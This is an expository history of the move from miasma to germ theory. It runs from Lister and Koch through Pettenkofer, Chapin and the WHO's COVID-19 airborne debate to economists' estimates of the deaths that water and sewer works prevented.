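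Joseph Lister, a surgeon in Glasgow, read Pasteur's work in 1865 and reasoned that germs made wounds rot, as they did broth. Boiling killed the germs in broth but would injure a patient, so Lister needed a chemical. For his first antiseptic he chose carbolic acid, a product of coal tar, after hearing that the town of Carlisle was treating its sewage with it. The acid had removed the smell from the fields where the sewage was spread, and had reportedly killed parasites that infested the cattle there. Robert Angus Smith, the chemist who measured the organic matter in Manchester's air, had helped to develop this kind of treatment as part of the campaign against bad smells.

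Joseph Lister soaked dressings in carbolic acid and laid them on compound fractures, in which the broken bone pierces the skin. Surgeons often amputated such limbs to prevent a fatal infection. Of the first 11 patients he described, nine recovered and kept the limb. He later reported that 16 of 35 amputation patients had died in 1864 and 1866, before he used the method on them, compared with 6 of 40 from 1867 to 1869. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall in the death rate is 11 to 51 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but he treated the two groups in different years, and other differences between them may have affected the results.

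Lister's results were better evidence that his dressings worked than that germs caused infection. Carbolic acid kills bacteria but also masks the smell of a wound, so a surgeon who feared bad air also had a reason to use it. Lawson Tait, a Birmingham surgeon who rejected the germ theory, had very good results in abdominal operations using soap, water and great cleanliness.

Lister was also wrong about where most of the germs came from. He thought the air was a major danger, but most of the bacteria that infect wounds come from hands, instruments and the patient's own skin. From 1871 he had assistants spray carbolic acid over the patient during operations, which irritated everyone's skin and lungs. In 1890 he said he was ashamed of ever having recommended the spray.

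### What Koch asked for as proof

Before the 1870s, doctors blamed most diseases on many different causes. *The doctrine of specific etiology* (Ross, 2018) lists the supposed causes of cholera, including noxious air, too much alcohol, too little exercise, mental exhaustion and a lack of religious belief. Almost every patient had been exposed to at least one of them, so doctors could explain every case afterwards but could not predict who would fall ill or say how to prevent the disease.

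In 1876 Robert Koch, a country doctor in Prussia, traced anthrax to a specific bacterium. Earlier researchers had seen tiny rods in the blood of cattle that died of the disease, but the rods might have been harmless or a product of the disease rather than its cause. Koch grew them in fluid from the eyes of cattle, watched them form spores, and used the cultures to give mice anthrax. Some pastures killed cattle year after year, which had favoured the older theories because the ground itself seemed poisonous. Koch could explain these deaths by spores surviving in the soil.

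Growing a microbe through many cultures dilutes whatever came with it. If a researcher moves one-hundredth of each culture into fresh fluid, lets it grow, and does this ten times, only one part in 10²⁰ of the original blood is left, so an ordinary poison would have disappeared. Farr's zymotic materials could multiply, however, so dilution did not rule them out. Filtration was a better test. In 1877 Pasteur filtered the rods out of infected fluid and found that the clear liquid no longer gave animals anthrax.

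Tuberculosis was harder to study, because its bacterium is difficult to see and grows very slowly. Koch found a dye that made it visible, grew it on solidified blood serum and infected guinea pigs with it. He announced the result in Berlin in March 1882. That November his former pupil Henry Gradle explained the new standard of proof in a Chicago lecture, which Popular Science's *From the archives* reprints. Researchers had to find the same bacterium in every case of a disease, and then reproduce the disease with that bacterium alone. Gradle thought that anthrax, tuberculosis, relapsing fever and abscesses were almost the only human illnesses that had met this standard.

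Koch and his assistant Friedrich Loeffler worked out a fuller set of conditions in the early 1880s, which people now call Koch's postulates. Cholera did not meet all of them:

| Condition | Anthrax | Tuberculosis | Cholera |
|---|---|---|---|
| The microbe is present in every case | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the cases Koch accepted as cholera |
| It does not occur in people or animals without the disease | Mostly | No, as doctors later learned: most infected people never fall ill | No: healthy people can carry it |
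| It grows in pure culture outside the body | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The culture causes the disease in a healthy animal | Yes | Yes | Not in any animal Koch tried in Egypt or India |

The German government sent Koch to Alexandria in August 1883 to investigate an outbreak of cholera. He found a curved bacterium in the intestines of people who had died, but the epidemic faded before he could show that it was the cause. He went on to Calcutta, where, according to *Robert Koch*, a modern account of his career, his evidence came from nearly 100 autopsies and from water tanks in which he found the same bacterium. He had it in pure culture on 7 January 1884.

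Koch had no animal that caught cholera, so he relied on what Ross calls natural experiments, such as outbreaks among people who drank from a contaminated tank. By 1885 he could make guinea pigs ill with the bacterium if he neutralized their stomach acid and gave them opium to slow the gut. This suggested that the bacterium caused cholera, but the conditions were very different from those in which people caught the disease in Calcutta.

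Healthy carriers were a more serious difficulty. Ross answers that a bacterium may cause a disease only when it reaches the right part of the body. This explains healthy carriers of many infections, but people can carry cholera bacteria in the gut, where the bacteria do their damage, and remain well. A better answer is that Koch's standard was too strict, because a cause need not produce its effect every time. Whether someone falls ill also depends on the dose, the strain and the person's immunity. The bacterium is necessary for cholera, but carriers show that it is not sufficient.

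Doctors had some reason to be sceptical in 1884. *On Some Points Connected with Cholera*, by a critic with an interest in India, recalls the "cholera cells" that three researchers had drawn in 1849, which turned out to be spores from food. The critic suspected that Koch had made a similar mistake.

Koch's discoveries did not immediately provide cures. In 1890 he announced a remedy for tuberculosis, an extract of the bacteria called tuberculin. Thousands of patients took it, but it did not work.

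### Pettenkofer and the soil of Munich

Koch's most formidable opponent was Max von Pettenkofer, a chemist who became Munich's first professor of hygiene. A medical digest of 1886, *Abstracts from Foreign Exchanges*, calls him a "bitter enemy" of Koch's theory. Pettenkofer argued that the cholera germ was not enough by itself, though he did not deny that it existed or that travellers carried it.

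Pettenkofer had begun studying cholera during the epidemic of 1854. *On Animal Decomposition as the Chief Promotive Cause of Cholera* summarizes his early view that decomposing excrement in the soil made a place susceptible at any elevation. He later emphasized groundwater. A falling water table left damp, airy soil full of organic matter, where he thought the germ could ripen and become dangerous. He called the germ *x* and the local condition *y*, and held that an epidemic needed both.

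Pettenkofer's theory about the ground explained a good deal. Travellers took cholera to Lyon several times without starting a major epidemic, which he attributed to the city's ground. In Munich, typhoid deaths tended to rise when the groundwater fell. Germ theory can also explain this, since sewage leaking into a well is less diluted when the water is low.

But Pettenkofer could not say what *y* was. *Cholera*, a report on the German debate, says he admitted that he did not know how dry or moist the ground had to be. *On Some Points Connected with Cholera* objects that the disease occurred both in parts of western India where water lay 800 feet down and in Bengal, where it lay only a foot or two down. Because he had not defined *y* precisely, Pettenkofer could always conclude after an epidemic that the ground had been ready for it, much as doctors who bled their patients could always explain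 a death.

Max von Pettenkofer's practical advice was still excellent. To keep the soil clean, Munich lined its cesspits with cement, built sewers, and replaced hundreds of private slaughterhouses with a single public one. Typhoid killed about 24 of every 10,000 residents a year in the late 1850s and fewer than 2 in the early 1880s. These works probably explain most of the fall, because sealed cesspits and sewers keep faeces out of wells and kitchens. The city's new supply of mountain spring water arrived only in 1883, too late to have caused most of it. However, typhoid was also declining in other German cities, and we can't know how Munich would have fared without the works.

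### A glass of cholera and a filtered river

In August 1892 cholera broke out in Hamburg, and by the autumn it had killed more than 8,000 people. Pettenkofer, who was 73, obtained a culture of the bacterium grown from a Hamburg patient. On 7 October he took bicarbonate of soda to neutralize his stomach acid, so that nobody could say the acid had protected him, and drank the culture in water. He had diarrhoea for several days, with large numbers of the bacteria in his stools, but otherwise felt well. His pupil Rudolf Emmerich repeated the experiment ten days later and was sicker, but also recovered.

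Pettenkofer concluded that the bacterium could not cause cholera without the right soil, and that Munich's soil was now clean. But the results were better evidence for Koch. The bacteria had multiplied in both men, and both had diarrhoea, the main symptom of cholera. Many people who swallow the bacteria get nothing worse, so the two men's survival could disprove only the claim that the bacterium always causes severe cholera.

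Hamburg itself provided a far larger test. It adjoined the city of Altona, and in places only a street divided them. Both took their water from the Elbe. Hamburg pumped from upstream of the city, though the tide could carry sewage up to the intake, and did not filter the water. Altona pumped from downstream of Hamburg's sewer outfalls, where the river was filthier, but filtered the water slowly through beds of sand.

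| | Hamburg | Altona |
|---|---|---|
| Population | about 640,000 | about 143,000 |
| Cholera deaths, 1892 | 8,605 | 328 |
| Deaths per 10,000 | 134 | 23 |

Hamburg's death rate was nearly six times Altona's, and some of the Altona victims had caught the disease while working in Hamburg. The air and groundwater were the same on both sides of the boundary. One block of flats on the Hamburg side received Altona's water, and its several hundred residents escaped the disease.

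Like Snow's comparison in south London, this was strong evidence about the water, but it did not prove that a particular bacterium was to blame, since sand also removes other organic matter. Laboratory work supplied that proof and a way to check that filtration was working. When cholera returned to Altona that winter, Koch blamed a filter that had frozen and let bacteria through. He recommended that waterworks test each filter regularly and stop using its water if a cubic centimetre contained more than about 100 bacteria. Engineers could not detect a faulty filter by smelling the water, but with these tests they could find one before anyone died.

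Pettenkofer's side continued to argue its case after Hamburg. In 1901 typhoid made 3,231 people ill in Gelsenkirchen, in the Ruhr, and killed 350. *The institutionalisation of infection prevention and control in Germany* describes the trial of the waterworks' managers, which began in 1904. The court had to decide whether they had deliberately added polluted river water to the supply or a pipe had burst. Emmerich appeared as an expert and still blamed the soil. Koch was right about the water, but he damaged his credibility by taking back his public claim that a burst pipe had caused the outbreak. He explained that he had not wanted to inflame feeling against the waterworks.

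### Germs in the sewer gas

Most sanitary reformers fitted germ theory into their own by supposing that germs bred in filth and travelled in its vapours. *Modern Sanitation*, an American essay of the period, suggests that typhoid poison spreads from cesspools as a "diffusive miasm—containing germs if you will". It draws on Pettenkofer's claim that coal gas could travel 20 feet under a street and poison people in their homes, and argues that typhoid could pass through the ground in the same way and reach even a well that stood higher than the cesspool.

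Householders who believed that sewer gas spread disease paid plumbers to fit traps, the water-filled bends that keep the gas out of a room. Traps keep out bad smells and some dangerous gases, but they did little against typhoid, which seldom if ever spreads through sewer air. Bacteria do not readily leave wet surfaces, and in 1887 the chemist Thomas Carnelley and the physiologist John Scott Haldane found fewer microbes in sewer air than in the air outside.

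At first, germ theory reinforced the belief that filth caused disease. Chapin (1910), in *The Sources and Modes of Infection*, recalls that when he became health officer of Providence, Rhode Island, in 1884, most people thought disease germs commonly grew in decaying matter. He writes that the new theory had "greatly strengthened" the old one. Researchers had found bacteria in everything that rotted and had said that bacteria caused disease, so it seemed to follow that rotting things caused disease. Gradle had warned against this inference in 1882, saying that no error had held back the germ theory more. The bacteria that rot meat are different species from those that cause tuberculosis. Yet Gradle thought that most disease germs probably entered the body with the air, and that the evidence that drinking water spread disease was slight and ambiguous.

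Others combined the theories differently. *Lecture on Cholera* uses Pettenkofer's idea of porous soil to explain how wells become contaminated, although Pettenkofer himself thought drinking water unimportant. The 1886 digest suggests that if there was any truth in Koch's claims about the bacillus, the bacillus would have to fit into Pettenkofer's theory as one of its agents.

This is why the historian Michael Worboys, in *Spreading Germs* (2000), refers to germ theories in the plural and doubts that British medicine had a sudden bacteriological revolution. Surgeons, vets, public health officers and family doctors took up different ideas about germs at different times, usually ones that suited the work they already did. Tulodziecki's *Abandoning the Realism Debate* reaches a similar conclusion from the theories themselves. It describes a slow evolution in which people absorbed parts of the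 zymotic theory into the germ theory, until none of its original elements remained.

Because the change was gradual, it is hard to credit a measure taken in, say, 1885 to one theory. A town that built a sewer that year might have had an engineer who believed in miasma, a medical officer who believed in germs and a council that simply wanted to remove the smell. The gradual change also allowed health officers to continue useful measures while they changed their minds.

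### Chapin against infected air

By 1900 bacteriologists had traced cholera and typhoid to water, food and dirty hands, and malaria to mosquitoes. These were among the best-known diseases once blamed on air. Chapin thought most of the others were not spread by air either.

Some of Chapin's arguments were very good. English officials believed that wind carried smallpox out of hospitals, because an inspector, W. H. Power, had shown in 1881 that cases around the Fulham Hospital in London became rarer with distance in every direction, up to a mile. Chapin pointed out that wind does not blow in every direction at once, and that schools and workhouses close to smallpox hospitals often escaped. Contact with patients and ambulance crews was also a simpler explanation. Near another London hospital, ambulance drivers stopped at pubs and children rode on the ambulance steps. At Gateshead, the medical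 officer traced 52 of the 56 cases within half a mile of the hospital to contact with patients. Distance from the hospital may have been a proxy for such contact, as height above the Thames had been a proxy for exposure to sewage in Farr's tables.

Chapin knew how easily people had been fooled before. Doctors had collected more evidence that clothes and cargo spread yellow fever than that they spread almost any other disease. All of that evidence was worthless, because mosquitoes carried yellow fever.

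Chapin misinterpreted the ease with which people infect those near them. According to Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, he took it as a sign that infection spread by contact, or by visible drops of spit that soon fall to the ground. But an infected person's breath is also most concentrated close to the mouth, and thins out as it mixes with the air of the room. Both explanations predict more infection at one metre than at five, so this pattern is not evidence for one over the other.

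Chapin knew of evidence that germs could travel further. After an outbreak of influenza in the House of Commons, the microbiologist M. H. Gordon had gargled with a harmless red bacterium and recited Shakespeare in the empty chamber. Colonies grew on some culture plates more than 21 metres away. Chapin thought germs lost their strength too quickly for this to matter much.

He also had a practical motive. He wanted people to wash their hands and stop sharing cups, and he had learned in Providence that they would not take this advice seriously while they mainly feared the air. He therefore proposed discarding airborne infection as a working hypothesis, though he left the question open for tuberculosis. He called his conclusions largely tentative in his preface.

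### From working hypothesis to habit

Chapin's hypothesis came to be treated as an established fact, and later researchers had to argue against it. In the 1930s the engineer William Wells and his wife Mildred, a physician, showed that small droplets dry out before they reach the ground and can then float for hours. *How did we get here* (Randall, Ewing and colleagues, 2021) quotes the Wellses' complaint that some people rejected the idea because it seemed to revive the "exploded theory of miasmas".

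Alexander Langmuir, who later ran epidemiology at what became the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), worked on infections among soldiers during the Second World War. In one study, researchers reduced crowding in barracks and found less illness. They counted this as evidence for large droplets, repeating Chapin's mistaken assumption that spacing people out would make no difference to an airborne disease.

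The Wellses' work led to a much better test, published in 1962. For two years, William Wells, Richard Riley and Cretyl Mills piped air from a tuberculosis ward to a room of about 150 guinea pigs, and about three a month became infected. Other guinea pigs breathed air from the same ward after it had passed under ultraviolet light, which kills the bacteria, and none became infected. Since the animals were never near the patients, neither contact nor falling spit could explain the infections. Health authorities accepted that tuberculosis was airborne, but did not widely accept that measles was too until the 1980s.

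### COVID-19

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) announced on Twitter that COVID-19 was not airborne and that claims to the contrary were misinformation. That July, 239 scientists publicly disagreed. WHO began promoting ventilation in November 2020 and accepted in April 2021 that inhaling small particles mattered, but it did not plainly use the word "airborne" on its website until December 2021. Jimenez and colleagues trace the delay partly to the habit of thought that Chapin started.

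The strongest support for Jimenez and colleagues' account is an error in WHO's guidance, which treated particles larger than 5 micrometres across as droplets that fall within a metre or two. The true boundary is nearer 100 micrometres, as William Wells had shown in 1934. A particle that wide has 8,000 times the volume of a 5-micrometre one. Jimenez and colleagues think the 5-micrometre figure came from tuberculosis research, where it marks the size of particle that can reach the deepest parts of the lung. The error could have survived for decades only if few people in infection control were thinking about how particles move through air.

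There are reasons to be cautious about blaming Chapin. Several of the people who wrote the paper had been arguing with WHO since 2020, so they were writing the history of their own dispute. The paper also lists other reasons for the delay. Hospitals were short of close-fitting masks, better ventilation is expensive, and officials who had called a claim misinformation would be embarrassed to adopt it. Not everyone followed Chapin in the early years, either. In 1918 the US Public Health Service warned that influenza germs were carried in the air with small droplets, and Chicago made ventilation central to its response.

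Some experts also had a scientific reason to doubt that COVID-19 was airborne. They expected an airborne disease to spread as readily as measles, and COVID-19 at first did not. Jimenez and colleagues answer that tuberculosis spreads only through the air and is less contagious than COVID-19. Their reply is good, but the experts could have made this mistake without Chapin's influence.

Cost and embarrassment do not fully explain WHO's confident denial in March 2020 that COVID-19 was airborne. Opening a window is cheap, and WHO had not yet said anything it would be embarrassed to retract. An inherited assumption about droplets explains the denial better. That assumption probably mattered, along with the shortages and the politics, but nobody has found a way to measure how much.

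The droplet theory had some practical success, because people who keep apart inhale less of each other's breath. But as with the navy's limes, people made mistakes when they began to change a partly successful remedy. Officials used the theory to choose new measures, such as plastic screens in schools, which stop flying spit but let floating particles drift round them and can obstruct ventilation.

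WHO began consulting on its vocabulary in November 2021. Its *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology for pathogens that transmit through the air* (2024) drops the division by size and calls all the particles, from the finest mist to visible spit, "infectious respiratory particles". It says that diseases spread "through the air" when people inhale the particles, at any distance, or when the particles land directly on the eyes, nose or mouth at short range. Six of Jimenez's co-authors were in the group that WHO consulted, and one of them, Yuguo Li, co-chaired it.

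The group could not agree on what hospitals should do. If people can inhale infectious particles at close range as well as across a room, staff might need close-fitting respirators, and sometimes special isolation rooms, for many more diseases. Poorer countries would find that especially hard to afford. WHO published the new terms without changing its guidance on infection control, and said it needed further research first.

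## Modern estimates: how many deaths sanitation prevented

Laboratory work showed how drains and clean water could prevent disease, but not how many lives they had saved. In England and Wales the death rate fell from 22 per 1,000 people in 1851 to 18 in 1900. Over the same period, towns borrowed to build waterworks and sewers, and their outstanding loans grew more than eightfold. But wages also rose and people ate better, so much of the decline might have happened without the sanitary reformers.

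### Food or drains

Thomas McKeown, a professor of social medicine in Birmingham, argued in the 1960s and 1970s that better nutrition caused most of the fall in mortality. He broke the fall down by cause of death and found that airborne infections, above all tuberculosis, accounted for the largest part. Sewers do not prevent tuberculosis, and doctors could not yet cure it, so McKeown concluded that people were resisting infection better because they had more to eat. He reached this conclusion mainly by ruling out the alternatives, without measuring what people ate.

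The historian Simon Szreter replied in 1988 that McKeown had put too many different diseases in the airborne group. Bronchitis and pneumonia did not decline along with tuberculosis. Once these diseases are separated, Szreter wrote, "the classic sanitation diseases come to the fore" (quoted in Chapman 2018, *The contribution of infrastructure investment to Britain's urban mortality decline*). Szreter credited local councils, which improved drinking water, removed waste and regulated food markets. He thought they may also have reduced tuberculosis by relieving overcrowding.

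National death totals could not show whether food or sanitation had done more to reduce mortality, because diets and drains improved in the same decades. But towns built their sanitation works at different dates, and since the mid-2000s economists have used those differences to estimate the works' effect on mortality.

### Comparing towns that built at different dates

The method extends the difference in differences that Simon's figures for south London allow. Economists collect death rates for many towns over many years and fit an equation of roughly this form:

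log(death rate) = β × works + controls + town effect + year effect + error.

"Works" is 0 before a town opens its sewers and 1 afterwards. Like the two subtractions in the London comparison, the town and year effects remove permanent differences between places and changes common to all of them, such as cheaper bread. The controls usually include wealth, crowding and the age of the population. After these adjustments, β is the change that followed the works. Because the equation uses logarithms, a β of −0.11 means that the death rate fell by 1 − e^(−0.11), or about 10 per cent.

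Towns did not choose at random when to build sewers, so simple comparisons of their death rates can mislead. Chapman found that English districts with larger loans had higher death rates, probably because unhealthy towns had more reason to borrow. That correlation makes sewers look harmful. Rich towns can make sewers look more effective than they were, because those towns could also afford better food, which may have prevented some of the deaths.

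The date a waterworks opened is also a poor guide to who could use it. *The global sanitary revolution in historical perspective* (Gallardo-Albarrán, 2024) gives the example of Tokyo, which opened its waterworks in 1898. Much of the benefit came about three decades later, when more households got taps. By one estimate, the new taps accounted for 35 per cent of the fall in the city's infant mortality between 1921 and 1937.

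Gradual benefits like Tokyo's can even reverse the sign of the answer. Suppose town A opened sewers in 1880 and is still connecting streets in the 1890s, when its death rate falls from 26 to 22 per 1,000. Town B opens its sewers in 1890, and its rate falls from 30 to 28. Sewers are helping both towns, but an economist who uses A as the comparison for B gets

(28 − 30) − (22 − 26) = +2,

as if B's sewers had raised the death rate. Statisticians have developed ways to avoid this, but Gallardo-Albarrán notes that the main studies in his survey did not use them. Nobody knows how much their results would change.

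Economists can check their estimates by looking at deaths that sanitation should not affect, such as deaths from violence. They can also look at airborne disease, since if new sewers seem to reduce bronchitis as much as typhoid, something else was probably improving at the same time. This check is less clear-cut because people who survive typhoid are weaker and may die of pneumonia or tuberculosis soon afterwards, so clean water can prevent some of those deaths too. One study of Chicago found that four to seven people died of other causes for every additional death from typhoid, while a study of more than a hundred Japanese cities found about one.

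### English towns

Chapman used the accounts of about 900 English and Welsh town authorities and the death registers for some 630 districts, averaged over each decade from the 1860s to the 1890s. He measured sanitary capital by the loans each town still owed, because councils borrowed to pay for nearly all such works. After 1884, when the accounts become more detailed, about a quarter of the debt was for water, another quarter for sewers and an eighth for streets. The rest included parks and public baths, but also gasworks and, later, trams.

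For example, Hull and Sunderland had similar life expectancies in the 1860s. In the 1890s, Hull had about twice as much investment per person as Sunderland, and its life expectancy was three years higher.

Chapman estimated that the investment explained about 30 per cent of the fall in mortality, after controlling for town and decade effects. He suspected that this was too low, because councils may have built when they expected deaths to rise. He therefore predicted each town's current loans from its loans in the previous decade, and repeated the estimate using only the predicted part. The share rose to between 45 and 60 per cent.

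If the death rate in a town of 100,000 people fell from 22 to 18 per 1,000 by the end of the century, the town would have 400 fewer deaths a year. Sanitary investment would account for 120 of them on the lower estimate and up to 240 on the higher one.

The lower estimate is safer because the higher one is correct only if old loans affected later deaths solely through the works still in use. Chapman admits that this is doubtful, since a town that borrowed heavily in the 1870s may have done so because of health problems that lasted into the 1880s. He tests this assumption with a second variable, spending on poor relief, but it predicts investment only weakly.

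His other checks are more reassuring. Investment had no clear relationship with deaths in childbirth or from violence, or with deaths in the rural parts of the same districts. It explains about 100 per cent of the fall in cholera, diarrhoea and typhoid deaths between 1871 and 1900, as one would expect if the works were responsible. It also explains up to 30 per cent of the fall in deaths from airborne disease. This effect may be real, because housing became less crowded or survivors were stronger, but nobody observed it directly. Without it, the works would account for far less than 60 per cent of the whole decline.

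Aidt, Davenport and Gray (2022), in *New perspectives on the contribution of sanitary investments to mortality decline*, added up what English towns had spent on water and on sewers separately, going back to 1845, and matched it to deaths within the same boundaries. This measures investment better than Chapman's use of outstanding loans, which shrink as a council repays them even though the pipes remain in the ground.

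They found that spending on water was associated with lower infant and child mortality from 1845 to 1884, and had a much smaller and less certain effect afterwards. Sewers were associated with lower mortality from all causes after 1880, and the size of the benefit depended on how much the town had also spent on water. According to Gallardo-Albarrán, water explains about 40 per cent of the fall in infant mortality before the 1880s. But infant mortality fell only slightly in some of these towns, so that share may amount to only a few lives there.

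### Paris, Sweden and other places

Paris allows a comparison within one city. By the mid-1880s most Parisian homes received clean spring water, but their waste still went into pits, tanks and filters that workers had to empty. The city did not allow landlords to connect a building's waste pipes directly to the sewers until 1886. Landlords were slow to connect because the connection cost up to 60 francs a year for each pipe, when an average flat rented for 300. By 1913, 68 per cent of buildings had a connection.

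In *Sewers' diffusion and the decline of mortality*, Kesztenbaum and Rosenthal (2016) followed Paris's 80 neighbourhoods from 1885 to 1913. They used rents to adjust for wealth, since rich districts connected to sewers first and were healthier to begin with. They had to leave out infants because many families sent newborns to wet nurses outside the city. Raising the share of connected buildings by 28 percentage points added about a year to life expectancy at age one. If the effect is proportional, going from almost no connections to 68 per cent added about two and a half years.

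The estimate is less certain than it looks. When the researchers allowed each neighbourhood its own steady trend, the estimate hardly changed, but its 95 per cent range widened to between −0.4 and 2.3 years. Sewer connections rose steadily almost everywhere, so some other steady improvement, such as better housing, could have been the cause. Nearly every building put up after 1894 had a sewer connection, and new buildings may have been healthier in other ways that rents only partly reflect.

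Gallardo-Albarrán's survey makes it possible to compare countries. These are the effects on infant mortality, converted from logarithms to percentages:

| Place and period | Works | Change in infant mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, 1880–1920 | Safe water and sewers | −21% |
| Germany, 1877–1913 | Piped water and sewers | −10% |
| Finland, 1870–1938 | Piped water, sewers and chlorination | −27% |
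| Sweden, 1875–1930 | Water, sewers or both | −16% |
| Switzerland, 1876–1901 | Piped water and sewers | −5% (could be chance) |

He concludes that infant mortality fell by roughly 10 to 30 per cent after towns got these services. These percentages are of the original rate, not of the whole decline. For example, if infant mortality fell from 200 to 100 per 1,000 births and sanitation reduced the original rate by 20 per cent, it prevented 40 deaths per 1,000, which is 40 per cent of the decline.

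The Massachusetts figures help to explain why some waterworks achieved so little. Safe water alone had no measurable benefit for infants there, and sewers alone reduced infant mortality by about 9 per cent, but the two together reduced it by more than twice as much. A family with piped water but no sewer uses more water and has no safe way to dispose of it. Waterworks in Germany also did little until sewers followed, although Finland did not show this pattern. Some waterworks also did harm, as in the many American cities where lead pipes poisoned infants.

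The Swedish result comes from Helgertz and Önnerfors (2019), *Public water and sewerage investments and the urban mortality decline in Sweden*. Mortality had not been unusually high in the five years before Swedish cities introduced piped water, so there is little sign that a run of deaths prompted them to build it. Waterborne deaths fell by about 20 per cent and deaths from all causes by about 16 per cent, which is hard to reconcile. If waterborne disease caused one death in ten, a 20 per cent fall would lower total mortality by only 2 per cent. Either clean water also prevented a great many deaths from other diseases, as the Chicago study suggests, or the cities were improving in some other way when they built. The Japanese ratio of one extra death for each typhoid death is far too small to explain the difference.

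### The American dispute

The most influential estimate came from a 2005 study of 13 large cities in the United States that had begun to filter or chlorinate their water. The economists David Cutler and Grant Miller concluded that clean water accounted for 43 per cent of the fall in total mortality between 1900 and 1936, and 74 per cent of the fall in infant mortality.

Cutler and Miller's figure of 43 per cent is slightly too high because of an arithmetical slip. Total mortality in the cities had fallen by 30 per cent, and they estimated the effect of clean water as −0.13 on the logarithmic scale. They treated this as a 13 per cent fall and divided 13 by 30. It is actually a fall of 12.2 per cent, which gives 41 per cent.

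The errors in the data were more serious. *Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality* (Anderson, Charles and Rees, 2019) reports that 79 of the 410 counts of infant deaths were wrong. Some were misprints, such as 865 deaths in Milwaukee instead of 856. A larger mistake affected nine cities from 1910 to 1917. Cutler and Miller meant to weight each racial group's death rate by its share of the population, but they weighted the number of deaths instead. In a city where 900 white and 100 Black infants died, and where white people made up nine-tenths of the population, this would turn 1,000 deaths into 820.

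The corrections reduced the estimated fall in infant mortality due to filtration from 35 per cent to about 12 per cent. Cutler and Miller (2020), in *Comment on "Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts"*, accepted this and suggested that the smaller effect was unsurprising because mothers breastfed their babies. Anderson and colleagues replied that most mothers in Chicago did not breastfeed exclusively, and that babies commonly got a gruel made with water and cow's milk.

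The two teams still disagree about total mortality. Cutler and Miller (2022), in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, put clean water's share of the decline at 38 per cent, close to their original figure. Calculating a death rate requires a city's population, which the census counted only every ten years. For the years up to 1917, Cutler and Miller used death rates that the Census Bureau had published at the time. The Bureau's rates for 1910 to 1917 assumed that each city kept growing as it had between 1900 and 1910. For later years, Cutler and Miller estimated population by drawing a straight line between censuses.

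The car industry made Detroit grow much faster after 1910. The Bureau's method gives the city just over 600,000 people in 1917, while a straight line between the 1910 and 1920 censuses gives more than 800,000. The death rate is therefore 1,894 per 100,000 on the first method and 1,405 on the second. When Cutler and Miller switched methods after 1917, Detroit's death rate seemed to drop suddenly. In a regression, such a drop could wrongly appear as the effect of something the city had built.

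Using one method to estimate population throughout reduces the estimated effect of filtration on total mortality from 0.13 to 0.08, which is about a quarter of the decline in mortality. Cutler and Miller correctly answer that neither method gives the true population, but a method that uses the 1920 census is better than one that doesn't.

Other choices affect the estimates nearly as much. Philadelphia opened its filtration plants one by one between 1902 and 1909, so researchers have to pick a date. Counting a plant's first, partial year as a whole year raises one estimate from 0.09 to 0.15. Using their own dates and equation, Anderson and colleagues find a fall in total mortality of only 2 to 4 per cent, which could be due to chance. It would account for 8 to 14 per cent of the whole decline. The 38 per cent figure is therefore at the top of a wide range and depends on the weaker population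 estimates.

The critics' main study, *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts* (Anderson, Charles and Rees, 2022), covers 25 cities from 1900 to 1940. The economists found that filtration lowered infant mortality by 11 to 12 per cent, but they found no clear benefit from chlorination, sewage treatment or bacterial standards for milk. They also report, in NBER's *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition*, that filtration greatly reduced typhoid and that chlorination lowered mortality by 9 per cent among Black infants but not among white infants. Black families may have been less able to boil their water before chlorination.

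These results measure only part of what sanitation did for American cities. Most of the cities had piped water before 1900, and mortality had been falling for decades, so a study that begins in 1900 can measure only the additional effect of filters and chlorine. The effect of sewage treatment is also a poor guide to the value of sewers, because a treatment plant mainly protects people downstream.

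Noghanibehambari and Fletcher's *Water is Life, Clean Water Means Health* (2026) linked death records to the 1940 census and found that men who grew up with filtered water in 25 American cities lived about 3.2 months longer in old age. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The power of clean water* (2025) compares this with a rise of about 174 months in male life expectancy for people born between 1900 and 1940. The gain from filtered water is roughly 2 per cent of that rise. The 3.2-month figure excludes infants saved by clean water, because it compares only men who lived long enough to appear in the records.

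### Works planned under miasma and works planned under germ theory

Even if clean water did cause 38 per cent of the American decline, the miasma theory would deserve little credit for it. The cities in the dispute installed most of their filters and chlorinators after bacteriologists had traced typhoid to microbes in water. Chlorine kills microbes that people cannot smell and gives the water a smell, so someone who judged water by its odour might have preferred it untreated. But the law of 1852 required filtration in London thirty years before Koch's work on cholera.

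Britain built most of its waterworks and early sewers before bacteriology was established. According to Gallardo-Albarrán, 95 per cent of towns in England and Wales with more than 10,000 people had waterworks by about 1880, so Koch's work cannot account for any lives that English waterworks saved before then. In Germany, 42 per cent of the larger towns had waterworks in 1880 and 92 per cent had them in 1900, so half of these towns built theirs while bacteriology was becoming established.

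The miasma theory may not account for all of them. Councils also wanted water for factories and for putting out fires, and American fire insurers charged more in towns without waterworks. Some officials had accepted Snow's or Simon's evidence about drinking water, which did not depend on knowing the microbe. The accounts record how much a town borrowed, and later what for, but not which theory persuaded the councillors.

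Sewers are the strongest candidate for a success of the miasma theory, because its followers wanted above all to get excrement out of the house. But the estimates show the clearest benefit from sewers after 1880, when the reasons for building them were changing. Davenport's working paper *Urban shitscapes and the late decline of infant diarrhoeal mortality* describes how many inland English towns had chosen toilets with removable pails, partly to keep sewage out of rivers. From the mid-1890s most of the larger towns rapidly replaced the pails with flush toilets. By then medical officers knew of the typhoid bacterium and were comparing cases street by street. Chapman's 30 per cent therefore includes works from before and after the change of theory, and nobody has estimated how much is due to each period.

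### Which diseases declined

Farr's zymotic class included smallpox, measles and scarlet fever as well as cholera and typhoid. Even the diseases that spread through faeces declined at different times, although cleaning a town should have reduced many zymotic diseases together if foul air made people ill in general. Davenport notes that cholera and dysentery had almost gone from British cities by 1870. Typhoid fell steeply until the mid-1880s, hardly changed for more than a decade, and fell again after 1900. Infant diarrhoea was about as deadly in the 1900s as in the 1880s.

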